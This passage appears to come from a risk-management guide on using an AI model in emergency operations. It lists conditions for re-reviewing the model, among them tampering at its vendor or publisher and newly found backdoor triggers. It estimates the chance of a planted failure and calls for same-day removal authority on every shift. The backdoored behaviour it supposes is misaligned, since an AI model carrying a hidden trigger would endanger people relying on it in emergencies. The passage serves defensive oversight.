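- The assistant gives bad advice in a drill or a real emergency, even if the staff corrected it in time.
- Somebody finds signs of tampering at the vendor, a contractor or the publisher of the original model.
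- Researchers demonstrate a kind of trigger that the earlier checks would have missed, or release a scan that finds more.
- The staff's results in drills without the assistant get noticeably better or worse.
- A year has passed, since gradual changes may not set off any of the other conditions.

News of tampering can reverse the decision without any new test. If investigators find that someone broke into the contractor's systems, the operator might raise the starting chance of a planted failure from 1% to 20%. The same two clean results would then leave about a 9% chance of a planted failure if the misses overlap fully. Adding the unplanted failures would bring *q* to about 18%, which is well above the 8% limit for a strong staff and not far below the 23% limit for a weak one.

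If the assistant performs well in a real emergency, the estimate should change only a little, because the emergency counts as one test and can't reveal a trigger that wasn't present.

A review can take months, and an emergency could happen in the meantime. The operator should therefore decide in advance which findings require removing the assistant from emergency use the same day, and name a person on every shift who can order this.
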